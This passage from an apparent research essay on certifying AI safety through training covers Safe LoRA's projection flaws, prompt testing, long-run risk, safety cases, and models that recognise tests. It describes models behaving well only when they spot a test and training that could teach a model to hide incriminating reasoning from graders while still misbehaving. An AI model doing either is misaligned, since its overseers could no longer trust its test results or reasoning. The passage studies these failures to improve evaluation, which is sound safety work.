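The improvement is large and needs no extra training data. In the second test, the model also kept what it had learned, as its score for summarising dialogues rose from 34% to about 50% with or without Safe LoRA.

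But these are measurements of particular models, and the projection doesn't guarantee that the next one will be safe. Unlike SCPO, Safe LoRA doesn't measure safety when it projects, and it has no bound that connects the subspace to harmful behaviour. V also contains everything else that changed between the two models, including changes that helped the model follow instructions and hold a conversation.

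The subspace can't be a certified region, because an update can stay inside it and still remove all the safety training. Subtracting V from the aligned weights does this. It gives the unaligned model, and an exact projection leaves the update unchanged because it already lies in the subspace. Unlike SafeAdapt's box of weights, the subspace has no bounds, so it doesn't limit how far the weights can move back toward the unaligned model.

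The faster formula that Hsu and colleagues recommend isn't an exact projection either. It multiplies the update by VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. Suppose safety training changed a layer by 0.2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Both directions are in the subspace, so an exact projection would not change an update of 1 in each direction. The faster formula reduces it to about 0.18 and 0.04.

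Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by undoing the fine-tuning. In the test with 100 harmful examples, it altered every layer, and the model's general quality score ended at 6.34, close to its 6.31 before fine-tuning. In the dialogue test, it altered only seven layers, which probably explains why the model kept its new skill.

Developers have to choose how many layers to alter by looking at the results. Altering about 11% of layers gave a good balance for Llama-2, compared with 35% for Llama-3. *SafeMERGE* (2025) later applied Safe LoRA to four families of models and tuned the similarity threshold between 0.1 and 1.0. For Qwen-2, it also built the subspace once from the base model and once from a model trained on 500 safety examples, and most of the projections were the same. That is reassuring about the choice of reference model, but the threshold is still chosen by testing, so it is only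 as reliable as those tests.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) finds that when LoRA is used to train a model to refuse harmful requests, the weight changes occupy a small subspace largely separate from the model's existing structure. This gives the underlying idea some support, because it suggests that safety training can be localised. It doesn't establish that every change within such a subspace is safe, which a certificate would require.

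### Prompts and long runs

Testing a grid of states is impractical for text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. There is also no obvious measure of distance that would let a test of one prompt cover nearby prompts, since a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. Random testing doesn't need a grid or a distance, but its guarantees hold only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and people who want a harmful answer will look for prompts that the tests missed.

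Small failure rates matter more in long runs. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a run of 1,000 independent actions has about a 9.5% chance of causing harm at least once. A series of actions can also cause harm even when each action looks acceptable by itself. Safe RLHF covers only single responses, so it can't detect this kind of harm.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during internal use of a long-running model that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and made other changes before restoring limited access. Test sets should improve this way, but the model had passed the earlier checks and was still unsafe in the new setting.

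These methods also lack the induction over time steps. RLHF usually treats a whole response as a single step, so it doesn't check whether a safe continuation will exist afterwards. For a model that edits files, the closest equivalent to a stopping distance might be a rule that it make only reversible changes. Such a rule could work for files, but not for an email it has already sent.

### Models that recognise a test

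Statistical tests assume that a policy behaves in tests as it does in use. A braking controller that receives only position and speed can't distinguish a good simulator from a road, because both give it the same inputs. A language model receives much more information, and an implausible company name or an oddly convenient password may be enough to reveal a test. The model may then behave differently.

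Suppose a model causes harm in 1% of real runs but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 95% of tests. It then has an 86% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure, compared with 5% if it recognised none. The tester would need about 6,000 tests without a failure to get the same evidence as from 299 unrecognised ones. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would provide that evidence.

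A tester who knew how often a model recognises a test could correct for it, but this rate is hard to measure. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and a tester can count how often they mention a possible test. This count misses any model that changes its behaviour without mentioning one.

Training can make the problem worse. An acceptance test can't distinguish an update that removes a harmful behaviour from one that removes it only when the prompt looks like a test, because both pass. Over many updates, the induction would preserve good behaviour in tests, which may be all the model has learned. Keeping the test prompts out of training doesn't solve this if they still look like tests.

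According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. They also recommend hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders. Otherwise, training could reward a model for leaving incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning while still misbehaving.

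### Safety cases for training runs

The same guidelines propose working towards safety cases for the reinforcement learning stage of training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. As The Indian Express describes the proposal, it doesn't require a new safety case at each update.

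By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its wider release. These reviews are acceptance tests with many updates between them. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring to limit the harm a model could do.

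Strict statistical tests at every update would take a great deal of computation. In the earlier illustration, holding 1,000 updates to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 took 99 million rollouts. If each rollout were an hour-long task, 10,000 copies of the model running in parallel would take more than a year. Reviews at intervals are therefore a reasonable compromise, but they can't show that every intermediate model was safe.

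InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports another proposal, from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They favour measuring capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

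A model can become less safe without becoming more capable, so safety checks triggered only by capability gains can miss the change, even if capability is measured perfectly. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, its general quality score fell from 6.31 to 4.54 and it stopped refusing harmful requests.
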